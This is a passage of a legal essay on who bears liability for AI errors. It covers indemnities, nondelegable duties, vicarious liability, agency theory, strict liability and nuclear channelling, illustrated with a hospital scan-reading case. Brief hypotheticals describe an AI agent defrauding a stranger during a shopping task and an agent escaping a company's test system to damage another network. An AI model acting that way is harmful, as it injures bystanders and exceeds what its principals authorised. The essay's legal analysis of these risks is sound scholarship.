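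The Directive lets companies agree how to divide some of the loss among themselves. A manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product can agree not to recover from that firm if the firm is small enough. The injured person can still claim in full from either company, so the agreement affects only which one ends up paying.

### Clauses between companies

Companies have more freedom to limit their liability to each other, but English courts still ask whether some exclusions and caps are reasonable. When judging a cap under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, they must consider what resources the supplier could expect to have to meet the liability and whether it could have insured itself.

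Whether a cap is reasonable depends heavily on the facts, as two software disputes show. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a faulty program overstated a council's population, and the council set a local tax too low. The supplier had 50 million pounds of insurance but relied on a cap of 100,000 pounds, which the courts held unreasonable. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a company claimed about 5.5 million pounds for a computer system that did not work properly. The Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the price paid, roughly 105,000 pounds, because two experienced businesses of similar strength had negotiated the contract. A court could uphold or reject the developer's 120,000-dollar cap. The cap would be easier to defend if the hospital had been offered more cover at a higher price, and harder if every supplier insisted on the same cap.

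A clause used in the English construction industry closely resembles the reviewer's. Firms that hired out diggers with drivers used a standard form under which the driver counted as the customer's employee, and the customer alone was responsible for what he did. In *Phillips Products v Hyland* (1987), such a driver carelessly damaged the customer's building. The court treated the clause as an exclusion of liability because it left the customer with no claim against the firm. It found the clause unreasonable. The customer had not chosen the driver, could not tell him how to operate the machine, and had hired him at too short notice to arrange insurance.

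In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a driver supplied on the same terms killed a man, whose widow recovered damages from the firm that owned the digger. The firm then used the clause to claim the money from the customer, and this time the court allowed it. The widow already had her compensation, and section 2 of the 1977 Act protects victims rather than regulating how those liable divide the cost.

These cases support the view that a contract can shift the cost of an injury even to someone who had little control over it, but only once the victim's compensation is secure. The wording of a clause does little to settle its effect, since identical words worked as an exclusion of liability in one case and as an indemnity in the other.

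The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* goes further by restricting indemnities between companies. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that influence important decisions in areas such as employment, lending and health care. Its liability section, which applies only to claims of unlawful discrimination, requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers. It also voids indemnities against damages for a company's own discriminatory acts or omissions.

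Suppose the scan-reading system missed more tumours in Black patients, and a Colorado court found the resulting treatment decisions to be unlawful discrimination. If the court assigned 70 per cent of the fault to the hospital and 30 per cent to the developer, the hospital would owe 1.4 million dollars of a 2-million-dollar award and the developer would owe 600,000. The hospital could not enforce a clause that made the developer reimburse its share, but it could still claim on its insurance, because the law expressly allows that.

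As an exception to the ban, an indemnity protecting the developer can stand if the hospital used the system in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or contracted for, and the developer had supplied the documentation the law requires. This follows control fairly closely, since a developer has little power over a use it warned against or never planned for. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* predicts that the ban will encourage developers to define intended uses clearly in their contracts with customers.

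The scan-reading system might also be a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) write in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that such devices fall outside the law entirely. The statute, however, exempts them from the sections on disclosure, review and enforcement but not from the section on liability.

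Colorado's ban might reach the reviewer's clause. It applies to any contract "for the use of" such technology in an important decision, as well as to contracts between developers and deployers. A court could decide that a contract hiring someone to sign the system's reports is a contract for the system's use. If so, the hospital could not make her reimburse damages for its own discrimination. The ban would not stop the hospital from seeking reimbursement for a missed tumour that involved no discrimination.

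### Workers who must reimburse an employer

The most famous English case on recovering damages from a worker began when Martin Lister reversed a lorry into his father, who worked for the same company. The father won 1,600 pounds from the company, which its insurer paid. The insurer then took over the company's rights and sued the son in the company's name.

In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the son had to reimburse the whole sum because he had broken an implied promise in his contract to drive carefully. The majority rejected his argument that the contract also contained an implied promise that the company would protect him through its insurance. On this reasoning, the hospital might recover from a careless reviewer even if her contract had no clause about responsibility. But if she read the scan as well as anyone could in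 72 seconds, she would have kept a promise to be careful, and the hospital would need the express clause to recover from her.

The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims against employees unless there was evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct. The rule remained law, but insurers largely stopped using it. Their agreement protects an ordinary employee better than it protects the reviewer, because she works on contract and her terms give the hospital a claim against her.

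California starts from the opposite rule. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires employers to indemnify employees for necessary losses that result directly from doing their jobs or following the employer's directions, unless the employees believed the directions were unlawful. Section 2804 prevents employees from signing this protection away. However, another section makes employees liable to their employers for a "culpable degree of negligence".

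If the reviewer were an employee covered by section 2802, the hospital could not collect the $150,000 from her. Its final share would rise from $1.73 million to $1.88 million. If the patient sued her directly, the hospital would have to reimburse what she paid. Calling her a contractor would not necessarily remove this protection, because California courts look at the actual working relationship as well as the label.

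*Lister* is easier to defend if we look only at the driver, who broke a promise to be careful, but Section 2802 makes more sense if we look at the business. A company that employs many drivers for years can expect some to be careless, just as a hospital that has people sign 400 reports a shift can expect some errors. Employers can include those losses in their costs, whereas one claim can ruin a worker.

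### When a consumer's agent makes a mistake

Companies that sell AI agents to the public also use contracts to assign liability for mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI launched agents called Dots, which work across the apps a user connects. The user gives them goals and decides what they may do without asking, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI changed its terms the day after the launch. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, users must now give clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor what the agent does, and they are liable for transactions it makes on their behalf. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause that makes users "solely responsible for the actions you take" with apps connected to ChatGPT.

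For now, users have real control over what their agents buy through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. A user who approves the wrong flights after seeing the dates has little ground for complaint. But OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

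Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for 5,000 dollars. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user had authorised the spending, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. OpenAI's terms make sellers responsible for delivery and returns and preserve the usual rights to dispute a card payment, but Wagman finds no clear rule on who pays for the agent's poor judgment.

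Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, just as a company must honor contracts that its human agent signs. If that principle covers private users, the holidaymaker owes the airline its fare. But that doesn't mean OpenAI should owe the holidaymaker nothing for an agent that ignored clear instructions. And because of privity, OpenAI's terms cannot govern a claim by a stranger whom an agent harms, for example by publishing something false about her.

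The duty to monitor is the weakest part of these terms. Watching an agent closely enough to catch every bad booking could take a user as much work as making the bookings herself. If she relies on it as OpenAI hopes she will, she may be no more likely to catch a particular error than the reviewer is in 72 seconds. But she still controls the spending limit, so it is fairer to hold her liable for a 5,000-dollar loss than for an unlimited one.

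Card companies have shown that liability assigned by agreement can follow control. Wagman notes that when they introduced chip cards, they made whichever party had not adopted the new technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. A shop could avoid this liability by buying a new terminal. A comparable rule for AI agents might make the user liable when the instructions were vague and the provider liable when the agent ignored clear ones, though people would often disagree about which had happened.

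### The Munich ruling on "users can check"

Google made a related argument about checking in a German case over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Two publishers in Munich found that searching for one of their names together with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that associated them with subscription traps and dubious companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. None of the pages the summary linked to made that association.

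On 28 May 2026, the regional court in Munich rejected Google's defence that sensible users would see that the summary drew on other people's websites, could follow the links, and knew not to trust AI blindly (LG München I, 2026). A publisher is normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. The judges compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The summary formed a complete answer, with no indication that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

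The court held Google liable because Google controlled the system. Google had introduced it, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court treated the output as Google's own statement. The judges also saw that the publishers might otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the false claims.

The ruling is a limited guide to who should pay for AI errors. It is an interim injunction that orders Google to stop making the statements but awards no damages, and German law does not require fault for such an order. The publishers had also complained to Google in February, and the court found that Google had still not checked the summary against its sources. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google planned to appeal.

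*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that other German courts have been moving in a similar direction. They do not, however, treat every AI summary as its provider's own statement. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (SKW Schwarz, 2026) describes a Berlin ruling from four days later, in which Google defeated a perfume brand's complaint that AI Overviews pointed shoppers to cheap imitations. That case concerned trademarks, and the summaries stayed close to the search results, with a link for each statement.

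A clearer warning might help a provider in England. According to A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce thinks a company is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it labels its output as AI-generated and states that nobody has reviewed it. That is reasonable when the person complaining is a user who read the warning and relied on the answer anyway. The warning is a weaker defence against the publishers, who had not agreed to Google's terms and could not make anyone follow the links.

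## Duties that cannot be passed to someone else

The reviewer's contract does not stop the patient from suing the hospital, but she still needs a ground for her claim. In English law, someone who takes reasonable care in choosing an independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's negligence. If I hire a reputable removal firm and its driver negligently hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim against the firm but not me. The reviewer works on contract, so the hospital might hope to use the same defence.

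Nondelegable duties are an exception to this rule. Despite the name, a person who owes such a duty can usually hand over the work, but she remains liable if it is done badly. An ordinary duty requires her to be careful in what she does herself, while a nondelegable duty also requires that anyone who does the work for her be careful. If they are not, she has breached her own duty, however well she chose them.

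Lord Blackburn gave the classic statement of the rule in 1881, in a dispute between neighbouring landowners. The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) quotes it at length. A person who owes such a duty may hire a contractor to perform it and "stipulate for an indemnity from him if it is not performed", but stays liable to anyone injured. Two years later, Blackburn applied the rule to a householder whose builder had cut carelessly into a shared wall and brought down part of the house next door. The householder had to ensure that the builder used reasonable skill and care, but did not have to guarantee that the wall would survive.

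### The mine owner and the motorist

In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1938), a Scottish miner was walking out at the end of his shift when someone started the haulage machinery, and a line of coal tubs crushed him. The company said that it had left safety to a qualified manager. The House of Lords held that providing a safe system of work was the company's own duty. Lord Macmillan said that an owner without technical qualifications must perform this duty through somebody else, but remains liable however competent that person is.

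The judges had a special reason to reach this result. At the time, workers could not claim against their employer when a fellow worker's negligence injured them, so the company might have owed the miner nothing unless it had a duty of its own. Parliament abolished that rule in 1948, but the courts kept the duty and later applied it to contractors too. The duty protects workers rather than patients, but it suggests how a court would respond if the hospital said it lacked the expertise to judge an AI system.

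In the California case *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), Chief Justice Traynor held a driver liable for her mechanic's negligence, though he accepted that she had not been negligent herself. Ramona Rath's brakes failed, and she ran into Kathleen Maloney's car. Three months earlier, a mechanic had overhauled the brakes and fitted a hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have spotted the fault. Traynor reasoned that she benefited most from the car and that she could choose a mechanic with enough money to pay damages, demand an indemnity from him, and insure herself.

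Traynor refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures. He thought strict liability would require a new set of rules for accidents with several causes, such as a brake failure combined with a broken stop light, and that only the legislature could provide them. He considered a nondelegable duty a more modest step, since it applies only if someone was negligent and merely ensures that the victim can claim from a person likely to be able to pay.

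He also relied on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Its categories mostly concern dangerous activities and public obligations, and they fit the hospital unevenly:

| Section | Who owes the duty | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 416 | Someone who hires a contractor for work that is unreasonably dangerous without special precautions | Doubtful, because the danger comes from the tumour and not from reading the scan |
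| 422 | A landowner, for the condition of the property | Would cover a collapsing ceiling but not a missed tumour |
| 423 | Someone whose activity threatens death or serious injury unless its equipment is carefully maintained | Arguable if a contractor's careless update made the system miss tumours |
| 424 | Someone whom a statute or regulation requires to provide a safeguard | Would apply if a regulation required a qualified person to check each report and the reviewer checked carelessly |
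| 428 | Someone who operates under a franchise from a public authority | Possible only if a court treated the hospital's licence as a franchise |

### The five features in *Woodland*

The leading English case looks instead at the relationship between the victim and the defendant. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Essex and suffered a serious brain injury. The council was responsible for the school, but the swimming teacher and the lifeguard came from a small business that it had hired. Before any trial of the facts, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the council would be liable if they had been negligent. It held that the council would be, and Lord Sumption listed five features of such cases, leaving aside those about hazardous work:

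1. *The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection.* Patients are one of his main examples.
2. *An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care and implies a positive duty to protect her.* The hospital had accepted the patient for treatment. It might escape liability if it had only read the scan for an outside clinic. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare*, a hospital was not liable for a laboratory it had hired to analyse a tissue sample, because the person concerned was not its patient.
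3. *The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs its duty.* The patient chose neither the software nor the reviewer, and may not have known about either.
4. *The defendant has delegated an integral part of that duty, along with the care of the claimant that goes with it.* Reading scans is part of diagnosis. The hospital could object that the reviewer handles images and never has a patient in her care, but the patient depends on that reading as much as on anything her doctor does in person.
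5. *The contractor was negligent in performing the delegated task itself.* Skimming the scan in 20 seconds would count. If the reviewer did all that anyone could in 72 seconds, the patient has to find negligence somewhere else.

An earlier judgment had suggested that the defendant must control the place where the injury happens. Lord Sumption disagreed, and said that a defendant with a nondelegable duty is liable even if he lacks that control. The relevant control is over the claimant, for the purpose of the task. The council had it because it could decide that the girl would be at the pool, even though it could not supervise every stroke there.

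Lady Hale explained the result with three imaginary girls, each injured by careless swimming staff. Amelia's parents pay for a private school, so she can sue under a contract. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is liable for what they do. Clara's school hires a contractor, and without a nondelegable duty she could not claim against the school. Lady Hale thought ordinary people would find the difference baffling. She also answered Glanville Williams, a legal scholar who argued in 1956 that liability should rest with whoever was at fault, since contractors were often richer than the people who hired them. She pointed out that large organisations now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. A reviewer with 150,000 dollars and no insurance is an example of such a contractor.

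### The taskforce's NHS example

The UK taskforce's final statement discusses nondelegable duties, which its January 2026 draft did not (Mills & Reeve). In the taskforce's example, an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect is the developer's fault. This is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care that the Trust has taken on (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

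The Trust can then seek a contribution from the developer, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain in *New tech, old law part 2*. It can do so only if the developer is also liable to the patient. According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. A developer that knew its system missed very faint tumours would meet this description.

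### If nobody was careless

The taskforce's example does not settle the difficult case in which a tool is defective even though everyone involved was careful. Suppose the developer tested its system thoroughly, the hospital checked it against old scans and allowed ten minutes for each review, and the reviewer read the scan as well as anyone could. The system still misses the tumour because of a defect that no reasonable test would have revealed.

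The patient would probably lose under the reasoning in *Woodland*. Lady Hale described the hospital's kind of duty as one to see that whoever does the work does it without fault, and here nobody was at fault. Traynor's court drew the same conclusion in *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), decided on the same day as *Maloney*. A driver's brakes had failed because of an amateurish repair to the brake line, but no evidence showed who had made it. The court let him try to prove that the defect was older than his ownership of the car and that no reasonable inspection since then would have found it. If he proved both, he had not breached his duty, even though it was nondelegable. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts a similar defence when a clinician reasonably relies on a wrong AI output. The patient might then have to seek compensation from the developer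 or supplier.

This is compatible with Mishcon de Reya's reading, because a Trust can carefully adopt a tool that its developer built carelessly. A Trust would then be liable for the developer's negligence as well as its own, but not for a failure that involved no negligence.

Even this more limited liability may go further than *Woodland*, because a developer that sells equipment is not obviously performing the hospital's task. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a worker was blinded in one eye when a badly made metal tool splintered. The House of Lords held that his employer, which had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, was not liable for the manufacturer's negligence. Parliament reversed this result for employees in 1969, but not for patients. The taskforce may answer that a diagnostic system, unlike a metal tool, performs part of the diagnosis that the hospital undertook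 to provide. That argument is stronger for a system that drafts whole reports than for one that sharpens an image.

A court could go further and treat the software's errors as if a person had made them, by asking whether a human reader who missed this tumour would have been negligent. The best argument for doing so is that patients could otherwise lose protection when software replaces people. Suppose human readers would miss two tumours in every 2,000 scans, one of them through carelessness, and a new system misses only one, without anyone being careless. Fewer patients are harmed, but the one who is harmed cannot claim compensation, whereas one of the two harmed by human readers' errors could have.

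Lord Sumption made a similar point about schools. Until recently, their own staff did most of the work they now outsource, and the schools were liable for those staff. But he warned that the exception must not become so broad that it replaces the rule. Making a hospital pay when nobody was at fault would be strict liability, and Traynor thought the legislature should decide whether to impose that.

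The rules of evidence might narrow the gap. In *Clark*, the driver had to prove that neither he nor the garages had been negligent, whereas an English patient normally has to prove that someone was negligent. According to Mandagere, the taskforce suggested that judges could view a claimant's evidence more favourably if a developer failed to record certain inputs to its system that it should have recorded.

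### Vicarious liability and enterprise risk

Vicarious liability also allows the patient to claim from the hospital, even if the hospital breached no duty of its own, because it makes the hospital liable for another person's wrong. It applies only if a person committed a wrong, that person had a suitable relationship with the hospital, and the wrong was closely enough connected with their work.

Courts once defined that relationship by the employer's control over how the work was done, a test that was hard to apply to skilled staff. In *Gold v Essex County Council* (1942), the court held that a hospital could be liable for a radiographer even though it could not be expected to supervise his skilled work. Courts have since paid more attention to how far a worker is integrated into the business, and they now include relationships similar to employment, but not genuinely independent contractors.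 In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays was not vicariously liable for assaults by a self-employed doctor who examined its job applicants. The reviewer works the hospital's shifts, on its system and at its pace, so she looks more like an employee than that doctor did. If she ran her own business and read scans for a dozen hospitals, she would look much less like one.

The hospital is vicariously liable only if she committed a wrong, whatever her status. If she read the scan as well as was possible in 72 seconds, the hospital may be liable for setting that pace, but not vicariously liable for her reading.

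The Supreme Court of Canada's *Bazley v. Curry* (1999) gives an influential justification for making a careful employer pay for an employee's wrong. A charity that ran homes for troubled children hired a man after checks suggested he was suitable. He was a paedophile, and he abused children in its care. The court held the charity vicariously liable because the job, which included bathing children and putting them to bed, had materially increased the risk of abuse. The court reasoned that an organisation that creates or increases a risk should bear the loss when the harm occurs, both to compensate the victim fairly and to deter future harm. The wrong must have a real connection to the risks of the business, because otherwise employers would become "involuntary" insurers.

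This enterprise-risk reasoning fits the hospital and its 400 reports a shift, but it applies equally to risks a business creates by using independent contractors, for whom the business is not vicariously liable. *A Critique of the Enterprise Risk Theory of Vicarious Liability* (2019) argues that the theory cannot explain the limits of vicarious liability. It adds that Australia's High Court seems to have abandoned the theory and that some UK Supreme Court judges have expressed reservations about it.

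The taskforce finds that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, although the reasoning seems to cover AI too, since running a system creates a risk of errors just as employing tired people does. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for which the hospital could be liable. Burges Salmon notes that an employer can still be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI.

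### Treating an AI system as an agent

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes a way round this obstacle. Courts would treat an AI system as if it were an agent, someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. Lior considers other analogies, including products, animals and children, and finds that agency fits best, because an AI system works with some independence but towards goals that people set. Lior also notes that the law already accepts non-human parties to agency, since companies act through agents. The comparison with companies is limited, because a company can own money and an AI system cannot.

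Lior's position conflicts directly with a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which states that a computer program cannot be an agent and is merely an instrument of the person who uses it. Lior replies that the comment describes programs "at present", and that AI has since changed. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the comment expressly includes programs that malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. Lior can more safely rely on the analogy to agency, which does not require software to be an agent in the full legal sense.

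Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that because AI systems are "inherently insolvent", the principal who pays should be whoever has the most power to affect the system by monitoring, supervising and guiding it. At first that will often be the developer, and as use spreads it will more often be the operator. If there are several principals, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. In the patient's case, the principals would probably be the developer and the hospital. The reviewer would be an unlikely choice because she can only accept or refuse individual reports. Lior would therefore make people pay without proof of their own fault, but would choose them largely by their control.

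Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to this approach for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. He argues that it would leave gaps, because employers are not liable for everything an employee does. Suppose a user sends an AI agent to buy supplies for a party, and along the way it defrauds a stranger for reasons unrelated to the party. A court would have to stretch the doctrine to say that the fraud was part of the agent's job. Lior argues that this problem does not arise, because an AI system exists only to carry out its tasks and has no private errands. Her argument is better, because the exception for private errands protects employers from paying for what employees do in their separate lives, and software has no separate life.

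Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is harder to answer. A developer releases its model without safeguards for anyone to download, and a user's copy defames somebody. The developer no longer directs the model, so it is hard to see how the model could still be acting on the developer's behalf.

He also argues that the analogy draws attention to the wrong conduct. Suppose a developer carelessly gives a chatbot a faulty reference database, and the chatbot then tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe. The chatbot might have been reasonable to trust the database, so on the agency view there might be no wrong for the developer to answer for. The analogy could also create bad incentives. A developer might be able to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability either by training its model to refuse suspicious requests or by verifying users' identities. If the developer is liable for the model's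 "negligence", it has some reason to prefer training, even when identity checks would prevent as much harm or more.

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that it is often unclear what negligence by a machine would mean. Some systems produce a diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could judge. A court could instead compare the system's error rate with that of careful doctors, but if nearly all doctors come to use the same system, the two rates will match by definition and the system can never count as negligent. There may be no comparable group of people for a general-purpose assistant whose malfunction burns down a house.

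Scan reading is an easier case. A court could ask expert radiologists to read the scan without knowing the outcome or using the system, and use their readings to decide whether a competent reader would have seen the tumour. The court would then be judging the particular error, which matters because a system with an excellent record can still miss something obvious. The test is less useful for errors that no human would make, and it requires radiologists who can still read scans without AI. A court that extended the hospital's nondelegable duty to the software's own mistakes would also have to decide what counts as a careless mistake by a machine.

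Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage over American negligence law, which usually gives no remedy for purely financial loss to a stranger or for being detained by mistake. If an AI agent cheats someone out of her savings, or a shop's security system locks in an innocent customer, the victim may have no claim against a careless developer. Vicarious liability for the machine's quasi-intentional wrongs would fill much of that gap. He would rather extend negligence law to such cases, partly because a careless testing company or data supplier might also deserve to be held liable, and neither would be considered the machine's principal.

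### An undertaking the hospital cannot sign away

In *Woodland*, liability comes from an undertaking to the victim. The hospital accepted the patient, so it owes her a careful reading of the scan, whoever does it. It cannot end this duty by agreement with the reviewer, just as I cannot escape a promise to you by persuading a friend to take it over. The duty is firmer than most promises because English law does not let a patient waive a claim for negligent injury in advance.

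A realist cannot ground the hospital's liability in control just by pointing out that the hospital chose to accept patients and hire the reviewer, and could foresee that some reviewers would be careless. I can also foresee that some removal drivers will have accidents, and I am not liable when mine does. The hospital differs from me in its relationship with the victim. A realist should therefore require control only for blame and punishment. If a careful hospital hires a good reviewer who skims one scan, the hospital is not to blame and nobody should punish it, but it owes the patient compensation and an explanation. The realist can add that the hospital owes compensation only if somebody was careless, so the duty to pay still depends partly on people's conduct.

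Conventionalism explains more easily why the hospital and the reviewer cannot change the duty between themselves. The duty comes from a public rule about hospitals and patients, and the different American categories show that the rule could have been otherwise. But the judges in *Woodland* extended the existing practice, because they thought it made no sense to treat Clara worse than Amelia and Belinda. They reasoned that children and patients are vulnerable, dependent, and under somebody else's control. A conventionalist can accept these reasons by saying, as Vargas does of blame, that a practice needs a purpose, and that protecting people who have to entrust themselves to someone else is a good one. A realist will reply that the children were just as vulnerable before the court changed the rule.

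The hospital still has some freedom to choose what it undertakes. The British Ministry of Defence was not liable for the negligence of a hospital it had hired to treat soldiers and their families, because the army had only arranged the treatment and had not undertaken to provide it. A family doctor who refers a patient to an independent scanning centre may likewise owe the patient only a careful referral. A hospital could try to use this distinction by telling its patients that it merely "arranges" for an outside company to read their scans. But if its own doctors order the scans and rely on the reports to treat people in its care, a court would have good reason to ignore the label.

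## Laws that name who pays without proof of fault

If everyone was careful and the system still missed the tumour, the patient probably has no claim under *Woodland*. A court or a legislature could give her one by making somebody strictly liable. Strict liability is also stipulated, but by a public authority, and it binds people who never agreed to it.

### *Rylands v Fletcher*

John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired an engineer and contractors to build him a reservoir. They found old mine shafts full of earth and did not seal them properly. In December 1860 the water broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands knew nothing about the shafts and had not been careless.

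The landowner in *Rylands v Fletcher* had to pay without proof that he was at fault. In 1866 Blackburn, who later gave the classic account of nondelegable duties, said that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He considered this fair because the owner had created the danger for his own purposes and the neighbour had no part in it. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, although Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

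Rylands could not have stopped the leak, but he chose to have a reservoir. Strict liability often rests on control over the activity rather than the accident. It may also require that the harm was foreseeable. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent spilled at a tannery had seeped into a borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable because, at the time of the spills, no reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of damage.

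The rule would not help the patient, because English courts confine it to exceptional dangers that escape from the defendant's land, and it does not cover personal injury. An AI agent that escaped from a company's test system and damaged a stranger's network would be more like the water, but a judge would have to stretch a rule about land to cover it. American courts recognise a broader category of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, which are uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Reading scans is unlikely to qualify, since almost every hospital does it and it makes patients safer overall.

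### Defective products

In 1957 William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a machine his wife had given him when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to report a breach of warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that the delay did not bar his claim. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer that sells a product knowing buyers will not inspect it for defects is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. Because this liability comes from tort law rather than the contract of sale, manufacturers cannot set its limits themselves.

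The injured person must still prove a defect, and an error is not always a defect. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. People are not entitled to expect a scan-reading system to find every tumour. If the system misses fewer tumours than human readers do, the developer can argue that it is safer than the readers it replaced. A patient whose tumour was missed would have a better case if a rival system at a similar price could find tumours like hers.

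How strict the liability is also depends on the kind of defect. If one hospital received a corrupted copy of the software, American courts would call that a manufacturing defect, and the developer would be liable however good its quality control was. In many states, a patient who claims that the design was defective must prove that the developer could reasonably have adopted a safer one. If she claims that the warnings were inadequate, she must show that the developer should have disclosed a danger, such as the software's difficulty in detecting very faint tumours. In design and warning cases, courts therefore come close to asking whether the developer was careless.

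The 1987 Act also excuses a producer if, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, nobody could have expected it to discover the defect. This defence may well cover a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed, so the patient could lose under this kind of strict liability too.

American law is less settled than the European Union's Directive on whether software counts as a product. The *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, opens with a finding that rules made for tangible goods have produced inconsistent results for software and AI models.

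### Nuclear channelling

Nuclear law has the closest public parallel to the reviewer's clause, because it makes one party solely liable and releases everyone else. Western European states adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, when companies were reluctant to supply parts for reactors if a single accident might bankrupt them. The Convention has four main rules:

- Victims have to prove only that a nuclear incident at the plant caused their loss. The plant's operator must then pay, even if the cause was a supplier's cracked valve or a contractor's careless welding. The main exceptions are war and insurrection.
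- Victims cannot sue anyone else. Lawyers call this "channelling" liability to the operator.
- The operator must have insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee. Since 2022, member states must normally make it liable for at least 700 million euros per incident, and they may cap its liability at that amount.
- The operator can recover its payments only from an individual who meant to cause the damage, or from someone who expressly agreed to this in a contract.

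With channelling, victims don't have to find out which of several hundred suppliers made the mistake, and insurers can put all their cover for a plant into one policy. The rule about recovery allows private agreements once the victims have their money, as English courts did in the case of the digger driver who killed a man.

The scheme moves only the duty to pay. A contractor whose careless welding caused an explosion might owe the victims nothing, but they could still blame him, and a prosecutor could still charge him.

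Victims and taxpayers bear some of the cost of channelling. If the operator's liability has a cap, they bear the losses above it. Suppliers owe victims nothing, even if they were careless. Japan is outside the Paris Convention, but its law also channels liability to the operator, without a cap. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japanese courts dismissed a claim against the reactors' suppliers. The operator's compulsory cover of 120 billion yen was roughly one per cent of the compensation it later paid with government help.

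Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI in 2024. Developers of the most advanced models would have limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophes, and would have to insure against it. The scheme is easier to defend for catastrophes than for everyday errors. A reactor has one operator in one place, whereas thousands of hospitals may use a model in ways its developer never sees. If a statute made the developer exclusively liable for every missed tumour, a hospital that gave its reviewers 72 seconds for each scan would not be liable to its patients.

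### The person in the driving seat

When a car drives itself for part of a journey, the person behind the wheel has a role rather like the reviewer's, because she could in theory intervene while the software drives. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls her the "user-in-charge" and makes her immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. She must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends when the warning period runs out. The Act requires this period to be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must be able to respond safely if she does nothing.

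The company that obtained authorisation for the car is responsible for the driving and must keep the car driving safely and legally. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and it can be a crime for the company to give them false safety information or withhold information they need. To qualify, a company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to meet its obligations.

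Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer compensates anyone hurt in an accident that the car caused while driving itself, and can then claim against others who are liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer had no control over the car, but it received a premium for taking on the risk. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate what went wrong without deciding who was to blame. The law thus makes different people responsible for paying compensation, facing punishment and explaining the accident, and each has the means to do what is required of them.

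Parliament passed the 2024 Act in May of that year, and ministers have been bringing it into force in stages. The government has said it aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The immunity will apply only to cars authorised under the Act.

### Blaming the machine

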